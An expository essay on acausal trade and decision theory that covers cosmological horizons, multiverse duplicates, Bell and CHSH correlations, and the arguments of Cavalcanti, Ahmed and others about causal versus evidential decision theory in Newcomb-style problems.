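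The affectable universe is shrinking when measured on a grid that expands with space, and about three galaxies a year pass out of Earth's reach. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, a gravitationally bound group of about 55 galaxies, will remain within reach. Other groups will become isolated at about the same time.

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, as in the standard model, where w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. Ord (2021) reported estimates within about 10% of that value. If w were between −1 and −1/3, the limits would be roughly similar. If it were above −1/3, light could eventually pass any number of galaxies, so distance would never isolate anyone permanently. Whether two distant agents are trading "fully" acausally may therefore depend on how space expands long after both have chosen.

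### Seeing someone out of reach

Most visible galaxies are already beyond Earth's reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from a galaxy at that distance arrives stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field lie beyond this horizon. Ord estimates that people could still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies they can observe.

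If a galaxy is about 31 billion light-years away, astronomers on Earth will only ever see the first 4.1 billion years of its history. Events in it will seem to slow down as they approach that date, without ever quite reaching it. Astronomers there will likewise see only the first 4.1 billion years of the Milky Way, before the Sun existed. Someone who lived in that galaxy 3 billion years after the Big Bang could have affected Earth, but nobody on Earth can affect that person, so the isolation is one-way. The galaxy's present inhabitants and people on Earth today can never affect each other.

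An agent that can't talk to a potential trading partner has to predict what the partner is like and what it values, and one-way observation mainly helps by providing evidence for those predictions. Ord describes how astronomers might recognise a civilisation spreading across galaxies. If it left visible traces as it went, the region it had altered would look egg-shaped from Earth, with the narrower end towards us. From the shape, astronomers could work out where the civilisation began, how fast it was spreading and how far it had actually got by the time they saw it. A careful civilisation could hide this evidence by delaying its visible projects in each galaxy until light from them could no longer leave the region it would eventually settle. An apparently empty sky is therefore weak evidence that there are no partners.

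However, the evidence travels only one way. Anyone who sees what people on Earth do today is affected by them, so nobody beyond the event horizon can ever check whether Earth kept its side of a bargain. A partner there would have to predict human behaviour from general knowledge alone.

Seeing what a distant agent chose can also remove a reason to trade with it. If astronomers saw that a distant civilisation had already done what humans hoped for, an evidential decision theorist on Earth would have no reason to reciprocate. Observation helps an evidential agent most when it reveals how distant agents tend to reason but not what they chose in this case.

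### Copies in an infinite space

Nobody can observe anything beyond the particle horizon, the edge of the observable universe, because no causal influence from there can yet have reached Earth (*Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*). The exception would be a "small universe", where light would already have had time to cross the whole of space and no region would be hidden. Claims about agents beyond the horizon must rest on theories that astronomers have tested within it. Ellis and Uzan (2016) argue in *Causal structures in inflation* that this severely limits which claims about a multiverse anyone can test.

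In the best-known classification, the physicist Max Tegmark sorts parallel universes into four levels. Level I is more of the same space, with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, Tegmark (2007) assumes that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly, with random variations. If so, every arrangement of matter that could have occurred here does occur somewhere.

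He estimates the distance to the nearest match by counting arrangements. A region the size of the observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons. If each of those places is either full or empty, there are 2^(10^115) arrangements, so about that many regions should include a duplicate. The nearest one would be about 10^(10^115) metres away. The nearest match for the sphere of radius 100 light-years around Earth should be about 10^(10^91) metres away, and the nearest copy of any particular person about 10^(10^29) metres. The observable universe has a radius of about 4 × 10^26 metres.

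The matching sphere would create a twin prisoner's dilemma without anyone setting one up. For the next century, a person on Earth and her counterpart would have the same brain and the same perceptions. The nearest copy of just her body might be in different surroundings, in which case it would soon begin to think differently.

Nobody has observed that space is infinite, although Tegmark calls the infinite space of Level I uncontroversial. Ord notes that space may be finite, though probably much larger than any of the regions he describes. A finite space might contain no duplicates.

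Level II consists of other bubbles of space. According to the theory of inflation, space once expanded extremely fast. On some versions of the theory, inflation stopped here and in infinitely many other places but continues in between. The space between two bubbles grows so fast that even a traveller at the speed of light would never reach the next one. Tegmark contrasts this with Level I, where a traveller could eventually reach any region if cosmic expansion slowed down. If the expansion continues to accelerate, that difference disappears. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a paper on how to reason about the number of observers, makes the similar point that people beyond the event horizon might, for practical purposes, as well live in a disconnected universe.

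The levels still differ in how closely their inhabitants are likely to resemble humans. Other bubbles may have different particles, physical constants or numbers of dimensions. The same fundamental equations and arithmetic hold in all of them, but a bubble with different chemistry is less likely to contain someone who thinks like a human.

### Can choices match without a common cause?

A principle named after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggests that two agents who have never been in contact and share no past should not be correlated. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) explains the principle as follows: if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause, and controlling for the common cause removes the correlation. Such agents appear to have neither kind of link. Certain quantum measurements are a well-known problem for the principle.

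*Parallel Universes* (Tegmark 2003) argues that randomness in the distribution of matter makes duplicates of Earth inevitable. A footnote adds that the argument can rest on the assumption that correlations in this distribution vanish as distance becomes infinite. Nothing on Earth is evidence about what is at an arbitrary spot 10^(10^91) metres away, and a duplicate matches Earth only because someone picked it out for its resemblance. Two such regions match by coincidence, but once they do, the same laws acting on the same state produce the same choice in both, provided that chance plays no part in it.

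An agent who is deciding what to do cannot restrict her attention to exact duplicates, because she also shares an infinite space with agents who resemble her up to now and then choose differently. What she can learn about is a proportion. Let θ be the share of agents of her kind who cooperate in her situation. Suppose that she has no idea what θ is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She has seen m such agents choose, and k of them cooperated. Counting her own choice as one more observation, the chance that another such agent cooperates is

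(k + 2) / (m + 3) if she cooperates

(k + 1) / (m + 3) if she defects

The difference is 1/(m + 3), where m is the number of other agents' choices she has seen. If she has seen none, her own choice shifts the probability by 1/3, well above the 0.001 beyond which an evidential agent favors cooperating in the twins' game. After 997 observations the shift is exactly 0.001, and any further observation makes defecting the better choice.

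The general fact θ links these choices, rather than any past event. Once someone knows θ, it screens off the correlation, just as a common cause would. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives the difficulty of making AI systems do what their makers intend as an example of such a fact. If the problem is hard here, it is probably hard in other parts of the multiverse too. Correlation in an agent's expectations therefore requires a fact that holds in both places and that the agent does not yet know, but not a common cause.

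But the calculation assumes that she and the distant agents belong to one population, so that her choice is a fair sample of theirs. The best reason to believe this would be a shared history. A civilisation might settle many groups of galaxies, which the expansion of space then permanently cuts off from one another. The settlers would have the same ancestors and records, and perhaps the same programs, so the correlation between their choices would have an ordinary common cause. They could also agree on a policy before they lost contact, which would give a causal decision theorist a reason to adopt it.

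Shared laws of nature give much less. When astronomers measure a redshift, they assume that atoms in a distant galaxy emit the same wavelengths as atoms on Earth. But the laws that fix those wavelengths don't determine whether a thinking being will cooperate with a stranger. Similar evolution might give more, because living things everywhere probably face some of the same problems, and natural selection may often favour those that reciprocate. Biologists can only guess how often, since they have only one planet to study.

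Two agents who run the same decision procedure on the same inputs will produce the same output whether or not they share a past, just as two calculators give the same answer to a sum. But the evidence that they run the same procedure has to come from their history, the laws they live under or the way they evolved.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can therefore argue that, without a shared history, the correlation is only conjecture. Every pair of agents whose choices anyone has compared comes from Earth, and their similarities have plenty of common causes in ancestry, upbringing and culture. *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?*, a discussion of the basic idea, gives an example in which one program wants to fill the universe with smiles and another wants paperclips. They are too far apart for either to confirm that the other exists, so each has to deduce the other's existence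 before it can ask whether they reason alike.

Cosmology offers the sceptic a precedent. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction, including in regions that, on the older Big Bang model, had never been in contact. Cosmologists did not accept this as a match without a cause. They called it the horizon problem, and one attraction of inflation is that it gives those regions a common origin. (Ord's figures for a shared past leave out the period of inflation, so regions that they treat as unconnected may have been in contact earlier.)

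The precedent is weaker than it looks. The temperatures could easily have differed, so their agreement had to be explained by earlier events, whereas two correct calculators will always agree about the same sum. The sceptic has a stronger objection in asking how anyone knows that a distant civilisation is working on the same sum. Cosmologists can draw conclusions about places they can't observe because they have theories that predict how matter varies from region to region, but nobody has a comparable theory of how minds vary.

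*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) studies the proposal to cooperate with distant agents because their choices are correlated with ours. Treutlein accepts that a large enough universe probably contains agents so similar to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs. This is hard to dispute for exact duplicates in an infinite space, but duplicates make poor trading partners. Those that care only about themselves cannot benefit each other across a permanent horizon. If they care about the universe as a whole, they already want the same things, and Treutlein's model allows no trade between agents who are certain that everyone else is of their own type. A useful partner would have to reason as humans do but want something different, and the number of duplicates in an infinite space is little evidence of how common such partners are.

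## Correlations between distant measurements and what they show

A sceptic about acausal interaction between distant agents can appeal to Reichenbach's principle that every correlation has a causal explanation. Physicists have tested this by making spacelike separated measurements on pairs of particles. The results are correlated in a way that no earlier event seems to explain, yet nobody can use the correlation to send a message.

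### Two detectors with three settings

A source sends one particle to detector A and another to detector B. Each detector has a switch with three settings and shows either Yes or No. While the particles are on their way, an experimenter at each detector picks a setting at random. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, list what the experimenters find over many runs:

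- When the detectors are on the same setting, they always show the same output.
- When they are on different settings, they show the same output in 25% of runs and different outputs in 75%.
- On every setting, each detector shows Yes half the time and No half the time.

The physicist N. David Mermin devised this version of the experiment. Physics Today's *Is the Moon there when nobody looks?* (2025), a reprint of his 1985 article, stresses that nothing connects the three pieces of apparatus except whatever travels from the source to the detectors. It also shows a related experiment in Alain Aspect's laboratory in Orsay, France. There, lasers excite single calcium atoms, whose light travels 6 metres through pipes to the detectors. Koberinski and colleagues cite a 2015 test with photons as free of the loopholes that had allowed ordinary explanations.

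Quantum mechanics predicts all three results. The particles are entangled, meaning that the theory gives the pair a single joint state and does not give either particle a definite output of its own. In the version Schwarz describes in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, each switch turns a magnet to one of three orientations, and the detector measures the particle's spin along it. If the two magnets are at an angle θ to each other, the outputs agree with probability cos²(θ/2), which is 1 when the magnets are parallel and ¼ when they are 120 degrees apart.

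### Why prearranged answers fail

The obvious explanation for the perfect agreement on equal settings is that both particles leave the source with the same instructions. These instructions would have to cover all three settings, because the particles leave before the experimenters choose the settings. They would also have to determine each output, because if chance played a role at the detectors, the outputs would sometimes differ on equal settings. There are eight possible sets of instructions. One is YNN, which means Yes on setting 1 and No on settings 2 and 3.

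| Instructions | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY or NNN | Agree | Agree | Agree | 3/3 |
| YYN or NNY | Agree | Differ | Differ | 1/3 |
| YNY or NYN | Differ | Agree | Differ | 1/3 |
| YNN or NYY | Differ | Differ | Agree | 1/3 |

Since there are three settings but only two outputs, at least two settings must have the same output. So whichever set the particles carry, detectors on different settings will agree at least a third of the time. The source can mix the sets in any proportion and change the mixture from run to run, but the average rate of agreement will still be at least a third, so it cannot be 25%.

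The settings match in a third of all runs, so instructions would produce agreement in at least 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of runs. The results actually agree in 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of runs.

This is a simple form of a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964. It assumes that, given the instructions, neither detector's output depends on the other's setting or output. It also assumes that the instructions don't depend on which settings the experimenters will choose. If the results are right, at least one of these assumptions is false. The particles have a common cause, because one source emitted both, but if the assumptions about the settings hold, nothing about the emission screens off the correlation between their outputs.

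### Why neither side can send a message

Suppose the experimenter at A wants to tell her colleague at B whether to buy or sell some shares. They agree that she will use setting 1 for "buy" and setting 2 for "sell", while B stays on setting 1. If she chooses setting 1, B's output matches hers, so it is Yes half the time. If she chooses setting 2, B shows Yes in a quarter of the runs in which she gets Yes and in three quarters of the runs in which she gets No:

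½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½

B therefore sees Yes half the time in either case, and a million repetitions wouldn't reveal which setting she chose. The general condition, known as no-signalling, is

P(B's output | B's setting, A's setting) = P(B's output | B's setting)

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. She could send a message if she could choose her output, but she can choose only her setting. The correlation shows up when someone brings the two records together, which takes an ordinary signal.

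Her output still gives her evidence about a distant event, even though she receives no signal from it. If she gets Yes on setting 2, she knows that B's detector will show Yes if it is also on setting 2.

Even if distant measurements can't be used to send a signal, one may still influence the other. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which particles always have definite positions, the setting at A affects the particle at B. But experimenters can't know the exact positions, and averaging over the possible ones hides the effect. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, note that if the positions departed from their usual statistical distribution, an experimenter could in principle use this influence to signal. They also quote Bell's complaint that "signalling" is too vague for a fundamental law, because it depends on who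 or what counts as able to signal.

### A game that entangled players win more often

In some cooperative games, separated players do better with entangled particles than with any plan made in advance. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, describe one called the CHSH game, after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. A referee sends each of two players, Alice and Bob, a random question, either 0 or 1. Each answers 0 or 1 without communicating or knowing the other's question. They win by giving different answers if both questions are 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

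Let a₀ and a₁ be the answers Alice plans to give to questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the answers Bob plans to give. To be sure of winning, they need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁

but the three equalities make a₁ equal to b₁. Every plan therefore fails on at least one of the four pairs of questions, and the best the players can do is win 75% of the time. *Beware of Greeks bearing entanglement?* (2022) points out that they can reach this simply by always answering 0. Tossing coins together beforehand doesn't help, because the coins could only choose among plans that each win at most 75% of the time.

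Now each player gets one of a pair of entangled photons. Each player sets a polariser, a filter that passes light vibrating in one direction, to an angle that depends on the question, and answers according to whether the photon passes through. The chance that the two players' answers match is the squared cosine of the angle between the polarisers.

| Questions to Alice and Bob | Alice's angle | Bob's angle | Angle between them | To win, answers must | Chance of winning |
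|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | Match | 85.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | Match | 85.4% |
| 1 and 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | Match | 85.4% |
| 1 and 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | Differ | 85.4% |

No quantum strategy does better than this, although the ban on signals alone would allow more. An imaginary pair of boxes could win every time without carrying a message, as long as each box's output was 50–50. The game therefore has what *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) calls a "non-signaling advantage".

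The quantum advantage remains when the referee sends many pairs of questions at once and the players must win every round. Players without entanglement can improve on 0.75ⁿ for n rounds by linking their answers across rounds, but *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) proves that their chance of winning every round is at most about 0.809ⁿ, compared with 0.854ⁿ for entangled players. Over 100 rounds, that is at most about 6 in 10 billion, compared with about 1,300 in 10 billion.

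### Cavalcanti's marble boxes

Cavalcanti argues that, because of correlations of this kind, an agent who follows causal decision theory would choose badly in a game that a laboratory could stage. He begins with a version of the game that doesn't mention quantum mechanics. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a row of sealed boxes, and a game-show host called Bob has a matching row in Brisbane. Each box has a red button and a green button. The first button Alice presses on a box releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1. At the same time, her friend Charlie presses buttons at random on Bob's boxes.

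Bob multiplies the numbers on each pair of marbles and averages the products for each combination of colours. With r for red, g for green and Alice's colour written first, he calculates

F = ⟨rr⟩ + ⟨rg⟩ + ⟨gr⟩ − ⟨gg⟩

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take $1,000.

Suppose that each box already contains a red and a green marble with numbers on them, a for Alice's and b for Bob's. For one pair of boxes,

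F = a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g)

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is +2 or −2, so F is either 2 or −2. If the players' choices have nothing to do with the numbers, the average over many boxes should be at most about 2. Yet players regularly get 2√2, or about 2.83. Bob's explanation is that a mechanism inside the boxes somehow predicted which buttons people would press and numbered the marbles accordingly. (F is the CHSH game in another form. If w is the proportion of rounds won, F = 8w − 4, so 75% corresponds to 2 and 85.4% to 2.83.)

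If Alice is a causal decision theorist, she treats the numbers on the marbles as fixed and ignores any evidence her choices give about them. She therefore expects F to be at most 2 and takes the $1,000, although she has seen almost everyone who plays win $1 million.

Entangled particles can produce the same value of F without any predictor. In that case, what a causal theorist should expect depends on how she explains the correlation, for which Cavalcanti considers four hypotheses.

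| Hypothesis | Explanation of the correlation | F that a causal theorist expects |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | Nothing causes it | At most 2, in Cavalcanti's view |
| Non-local causation | One measurement influences the other at a distance | Up to 2.83 |
| Superdeterminism | The particles' properties are correlated with the experimenters' choices | At most 2 |
| Retrocausality | The experimenters' choices influence the particles' past | Up to 2.83 |

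All four predict the same observations, so Alice can't learn which is true by playing repeatedly. A commenter in *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell’s Theorem*, a forum discussion of the paper, argues that the problem disappears for a causalist who thinks of the two particles as having a single quantum state. That causalist would expect 2.83 and play.

Cavalcanti replies to this kind of escape that a reasonable person should give at least some credence, ε, to a hypothesis on which F is at most 2. Her causal expectation for F is then at most

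2ε + 2√2(1 − ε)

which is always below 2√2. If ε is 1%, for example, the limit is 2.820. Bob could require F to be above 2.825, and Cavalcanti's argument implies that Alice should decline even though she would almost certainly win.

This step confuses the average value of F with the chance of winning. If one of these hypotheses is true, it is true for every pair of boxes. So if Alice has 1% credence in a hypothesis that gives 2, her causal probability of getting about 2.83 is 99%, and the game is worth $990,000 to her. She should play rather than take $1,000. Bob can still create a conflict by raising the safe payment to between $990,000 and $1,000,000, but then Alice loses at most $10,000 by declining. This maximum loss shrinks as her credence in the hypothesis falls.

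Ahmed and Caulton raise a different objection, that Cavalcanti's calculation treats Charlie's choices as if they were Alice's own acts. To Alice, those choices are facts about the world, and she should treat them as evidence about the marbles. Ahmed and Caulton therefore call Cavalcanti's argument invalid, but they reach a similar conclusion with bets of their own.

### Betting on the detectors

Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about the experiment and argue that under three of them CDT recommends betting against the observed statistics. Under each of these three, there is a correlation with no causal explanation, either between the settings and the particles' earlier state, between the outputs of the two detectors, or between one detector's setting and the other's output.

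Schwarz describes one of the bets, from a book by Ahmed that makes the same argument. An agent chooses two different settings for the detectors (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3), then bets either that the outputs will be the same, which pays $2, or that they will differ, which pays $1. Since the outputs agree in 25% of runs, a bet on "same" is worth 50 cents on average and a bet on "different" 75 cents.

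Ahmed argues that a causal theorist will nonetheless bet on "same". The argument goes as follows:

1. If neither detector affects the other, the chance of an output at A should not depend on the setting or output at B.
2. Independent outputs can be certain to agree on equal settings only if each output has a chance of 0 or 1. If x and y are the chances of Yes at the two detectors, the chance of agreement is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 1 only when x and y are both 0 or both 1.
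3. Chances of 0 and 1 amount to an instruction set. The agent doesn't know which set it is, but at least one pair of different settings agrees under every set, so her probabilities of agreement for the three pairs add up to at least 1.
4. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. The larger of the other two is at least (1 − p)/2, so a $2 bet on "same" for that pair is worth at least 1 − p dollars. No $1 bet on "different" is worth more.

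So an agent who reasons this way always finds some bet on "same" at least as good as every bet on "different". If she takes it, she makes on average 25 cents less per run than someone who goes by the statistics.

Ahmed and Caulton conclude that anyone who accepts one of the three hypotheses has strong reasons to reject CDT, and they extend the argument to anyone who gives any of the hypotheses non-zero credence. They concede that the conflict does not arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every outcome occurs in some branch. A causalist can therefore avoid the conflict by accepting many worlds, but only if she gives the three hypotheses zero credence.

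### Must a causal theorist ignore the statistics?

Koberinski and colleagues deny that EDT and CDT recommend different bets here. Placing a bet neither affects the outputs nor provides evidence about them, so both theories use the same probability and recommend the same bet. This is clearly true of the choice between "same" and "different". The probability that the outputs agree can depend on the choice of settings, since equal settings guarantee agreement, but it is 25% for all three pairs on offer.

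Koberinski and colleagues also think that Ahmed takes the word "causal" too seriously. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early version of causal decision theory (CDT) in 1978, did not use that name, which came from David Lewis. Under CDT, an agent considers what would happen if they performed an act, and they should answer with the best estimate of the chances. According to Koberinski and colleagues, what matters is whether there is a physical dependency, and quantum mechanics describes dependencies that are lawlike without being straightforwardly causal. A causal theorist can therefore use the quantum chances and bet on "different".

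On this view, Ahmed and Caulton's bets depend on assumptions that contradict their own hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, the two outputs depend on each other without a cause, but the calculation assumes they are independent. Under another, one detector's output depends in the same way on the other's setting, but the calculation assumes these are independent too. Bell's theorem shows that anyone who adopts all the independence assumptions will contradict the observed statistics. An evidential theorist who did so would lose money too.

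Ahmed and Caulton anticipate this reply in a note, saying that the relevant chances describe single runs and may vary from one run to the next, so they need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that even if the chances vary, their average obeys Bell's limit if the chances in every run do, as long as the runs at each pair of settings are a fair sample of what the source emits.

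Schwarz reaches much the same conclusion, and says that "there is nothing to see here" unless he has missed something. He doubts that a chance measuring causal influence makes sense. Suppose an experimenter has set both detectors to 3 and already run the experiment, but hasn't told anyone the result. For 90 cents, she sells a bet that pays $1 if the outputs agree. Buying the bet has no influence on the outputs, so if chance measured only causal influence, the chance of agreement might be one half. But quantum mechanics guarantees that the detectors are already showing the same output.

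The reply is convincing where the hypothesis says that the outputs depend on each other or on distant settings. It is weaker where the particles carry instructions correlated with the settings the agent will choose. Koberinski and colleagues reject this hypothesis because another theorem rules out hidden instructions of the kind Ahmed and Caulton use. But instructions can reproduce the three observed results if their proportions vary with the settings, just as Bob's marbles can reproduce F. An agent who believed in such instructions would face a real Newcomb problem, because her choice of settings would be evidence about something she could not affect. Few causalists are likely to believe in them. Cavalcanti says that superdeterminism, a close relative of the hypothesis, has very low credibility because it requires a conspiracy between particles and experimenters.

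### From outputs to choices

Koberinski and colleagues do not conclude that a causal theorist who may use noncausal lawlike dependencies should also use the dependency between two copies of a program, though this may seem to follow. In a small Newcomb problem they discuss, an open box holds $50, and a closed box holds $1,000 if a personality test indicated that the agent would leave the open box. If the test is right 60% of the time, EDT values taking only the closed box at $600 and taking both at $450. They still defend taking both, because the choice cannot change the chance that the $1,000 is there.

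A causal theorist can defend this distinction. Someone who knew the test result would learn nothing more about the closed box from the agent's choice, and someone who had worked out what the twins' program does would learn nothing more about one twin from the other. In standard quantum mechanics, by contrast, no fact about the particles' past removes the correlation between their outputs. Also, each twin's act is one of the correlated events, whereas the bettor's act is not. So a causal theorist can bet in line with quantum mechanics and still take the $1,000 when playing against her twin.

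For evidential theorists, the experiments remove one possible objection to cooperation at a distance, that two events must be independent if light cannot travel between them. But the experiments do not show that distant agents' choices are correlated. The correlated events are the outputs, which are random and which nobody chooses. The experimenters do choose their settings, but the usual interpretation takes those choices to be independent of each other and of the particles. An experimenter at A learns nothing about her colleague's choice of setting from either her own setting or her own output.

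The twins could agree to use the same setting, then send the million if they get Yes and take the $1,000 if they get No. Their acts would always match, but half the time both would take the money, so each would get $500,500 on average instead of the $1,000,000 each would get if both always sent. Two copies of a list of coin tosses would match their acts equally well. An output also doesn't commit either twin to follow the agreement. A twin that gets Yes can expect the other to get Yes too, but if the other sends, the first still gains $1,000 by taking the money. Any reason to send must come from the similarity of their reasoning, which doesn't depend on the particles.

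The twins can agree without any quantum effects, because a shared deterministic program works like an instruction set and so has the same limits. If a referee gives two copies of a program different questions in the CHSH game, they win at most 75% of the time, whichever decision theory they use and however well each understands the other. To do better they need entangled particles, which someone has to distribute before the game begins. Settlers who were about to lose contact could take entangled pairs with them and use up one in each round. Civilisations that had never been in contact would have no such pairs, and could coordinate only as well as their separate reasoning allowed.

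## When one agent acts before the other

An earlier agent can affect a later one but can't be affected by it. Someone who lived in 1700 could plant trees, pass laws or run up debts that affect people today, but nobody alive today can do anything to her. Light could have travelled from her lifetime to ours, so all observers agree about who came first, though they may disagree about the order for agents far apart in space. In an exchange, the earlier agent has to give before she can see what she gets in return, so she has to rely on a forecast of what the later one will do.

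### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a forecast is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version Cavalcanti uses, a chooser faces a closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. He can take the closed box alone or both boxes. Before he entered the room, a predictor with a good track record had forecast his choice. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected him to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected him to take both.

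| | Predictor expected him to leave the $1,000 | Predictor expected him to take it |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| He takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The puzzle becomes an exchange if the predictor wants him to leave the $1,000, perhaps because she then gets it back. She is offering $1 million for $1,000, but she has to hand over the million first.

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time, whichever choice people make. For an evidential decision theorist,

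EU(leave the $1,000) = 0.8 × 1,000,000 = $800,000

EU(take both) = 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $201,000

The sums of money are the same as in the twins' game, so the threshold is too. An evidential chooser leaves the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A causal chooser assigns the same probability to the million being in the box whichever option it chooses, so it takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

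The forecast needs no backward influence, because an earlier state of the chooser can lie behind both her forecast and his choice.

### Is the past fixed?

The past is fixed in the sense that nobody can alter what happened, but the future is fixed in the same sense. *Decision and foreknowledge* assumes that facts about what will happen are as determinate and unchanging as facts about what has happened. Tomorrow will go only one way, yet people still have reason to deliberate about it, because what happens then depends on what they do now. This sense of "fixed" therefore doesn't support the argument, common among people who take both boxes, that today's choice cannot matter to the past because the past is fixed.

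The premise must therefore mean that the past does not depend causally on the present. That is also true, leaving aside backward causation, but it makes the argument the same as the one about a copy a light-hour away. Because the predictor acts first, the chooser can't influence it, but this doesn't show that causal influence is the only kind of dependence that should count.

*Can you control the past?* argues that people can "control" events with which they have no causal interaction, including past ones, and calls this "a wild and disorienting fact". If one of the twins ran yesterday, whatever the other writes on its whiteboard today has been on the first one's whiteboard since yesterday. Critics object that "control" is a misleading word for a correlation. It is certainly misleading if readers take it to mean that the past changed, since yesterday's whiteboard never had any other words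 on it. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed suggests that a decision of this kind is more like a choice between roads that were always separate than like a fork in a road.

Cavalcanti's variant of Newcomb's problem illustrates the same point. Besides the open box with $1,000, there are a million closed boxes, and Alice may open only one of them. One closed box holds $1,000,000. If the predictor expected Alice to leave the open box, he or she put the million in the closed box Alice was forecast to pick, and otherwise in one at random. Suppose Alice leaves the $1,000, picks box 3679 and finds the million. She can't think her pick put the money there, because it was there already. To leave the $1,000, an evidential agent needs only to expect that the predictor foresaw her pick. A causal agent gives each closed box a one-in-a-million chance of holding the million, so she values her pick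 at $1 and takes the $1,000.

The same reasoning extends, much more weakly, to real people in history. *Can you control the past?* describes someone reading about prison camps in the First World War and hoping that the guards were as kind as the evidence allows. The reader's kindness might be slight evidence of theirs, which would give her a slight reason to be kind. But a reader of history has already seen how thousands of people chose, so her choice adds almost no further evidence.

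### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed devised a betting case in which the link between act and past is certain and no predictor is needed. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. Suzie accepts one bet by raising her hand and the other by lowering it.

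| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does. She also thinks she is free, at least in the sense that it is worth using a decision theory to choose. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. As with the twins, the other two outcomes cannot occur.

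CDT nonetheless recommends raising it. If c is her credence in P,

EU(raise) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

EU(lower) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising her hand is worth $9 more to Suzie whatever c is. The calculation treats P as equally likely on either act, which follows from David Lewis's account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. On that account, the relevant possible world matches the actual one until just before the act, when a "small miracle", an unobtrusive breach of the actual laws, changes what the person does. The world of 10 million BC is therefore the same whichever way Suzie's hand moves. If she raises her hand and loses $1, the account implies that lowering it would have lost her $10, although nobody who lowers her hand in this game loses money.

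A causalist might give up the small miracle and suppose instead that the past would have been different. McNamara points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the standard theory leaves only these two options if the laws are deterministic. Letting the past vary gives the right answer for Suzie's bet. But Kment describes a companion bet in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, on whether the laws, given yesterday's actual conditions, determine the act. A causalist who holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary takes the losing side of that bet.

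Causalists have several answers. One, which Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* attributes to James Joyce, is that if a deterministic theory is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so she isn't really facing a decision. She can therefore consider only the cases in which the theory is false. This protects CDT from a counterexample, but it gives no advice to someone who is sure of determinism and still has to do something with her hand.

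Fusco's own answer responds to a related argument in Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Elga considers an agent who believes a deterministic theory and faces two cases, a bet on that theory and a Newcomb problem built from it. He argues that no single set of credences lets a causal decision theorist bet on the theory in the first case and take both boxes in the second. Fusco replies that the agent's credences need not stay the same, because deliberating changes them.

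In Fusco's example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to take the bus. An agent who is 75% sure she will stay values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. But as she walks to the bus, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw the trip. Once she is more than 40% sure she will go, going has the higher causal value. Fusco permits either choice, since each looks best to an agent who is sure she is making it. A causal agent who starts with one set of credences can therefore act on different ones in Elga's two cases.

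That may answer Elga, but it doesn't help Suzie. As she becomes surer that she will raise her hand, c falls towards zero and she expects to lose $1, yet she still prefers this to the $10 she thinks she would otherwise lose. The $9 difference doesn't depend on her credences, so deliberation can't remove it.

Kment changes the theory instead. An agent should hold fixed everything she takes to be unaffected by her decision. For Suzie this includes the fact that raising her hand is incompatible with P, given the laws. The result is a mixture of EDT and CDT:

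U(A) = w × (evidential value of A) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A)

w is the agent's credence that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, given that those facts leave A possible. Each value is calculated under the corresponding assumption. Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and she lowers her hand. In Newcomb's problem, an agent leaves the $1,000 behind if she is certain that her choice is determined, and takes both boxes if she is certain that it isn't. If w is the same for both acts and the predictor is 80% accurate for each, leaving the $1,000 is better whenever w is above 1/600.

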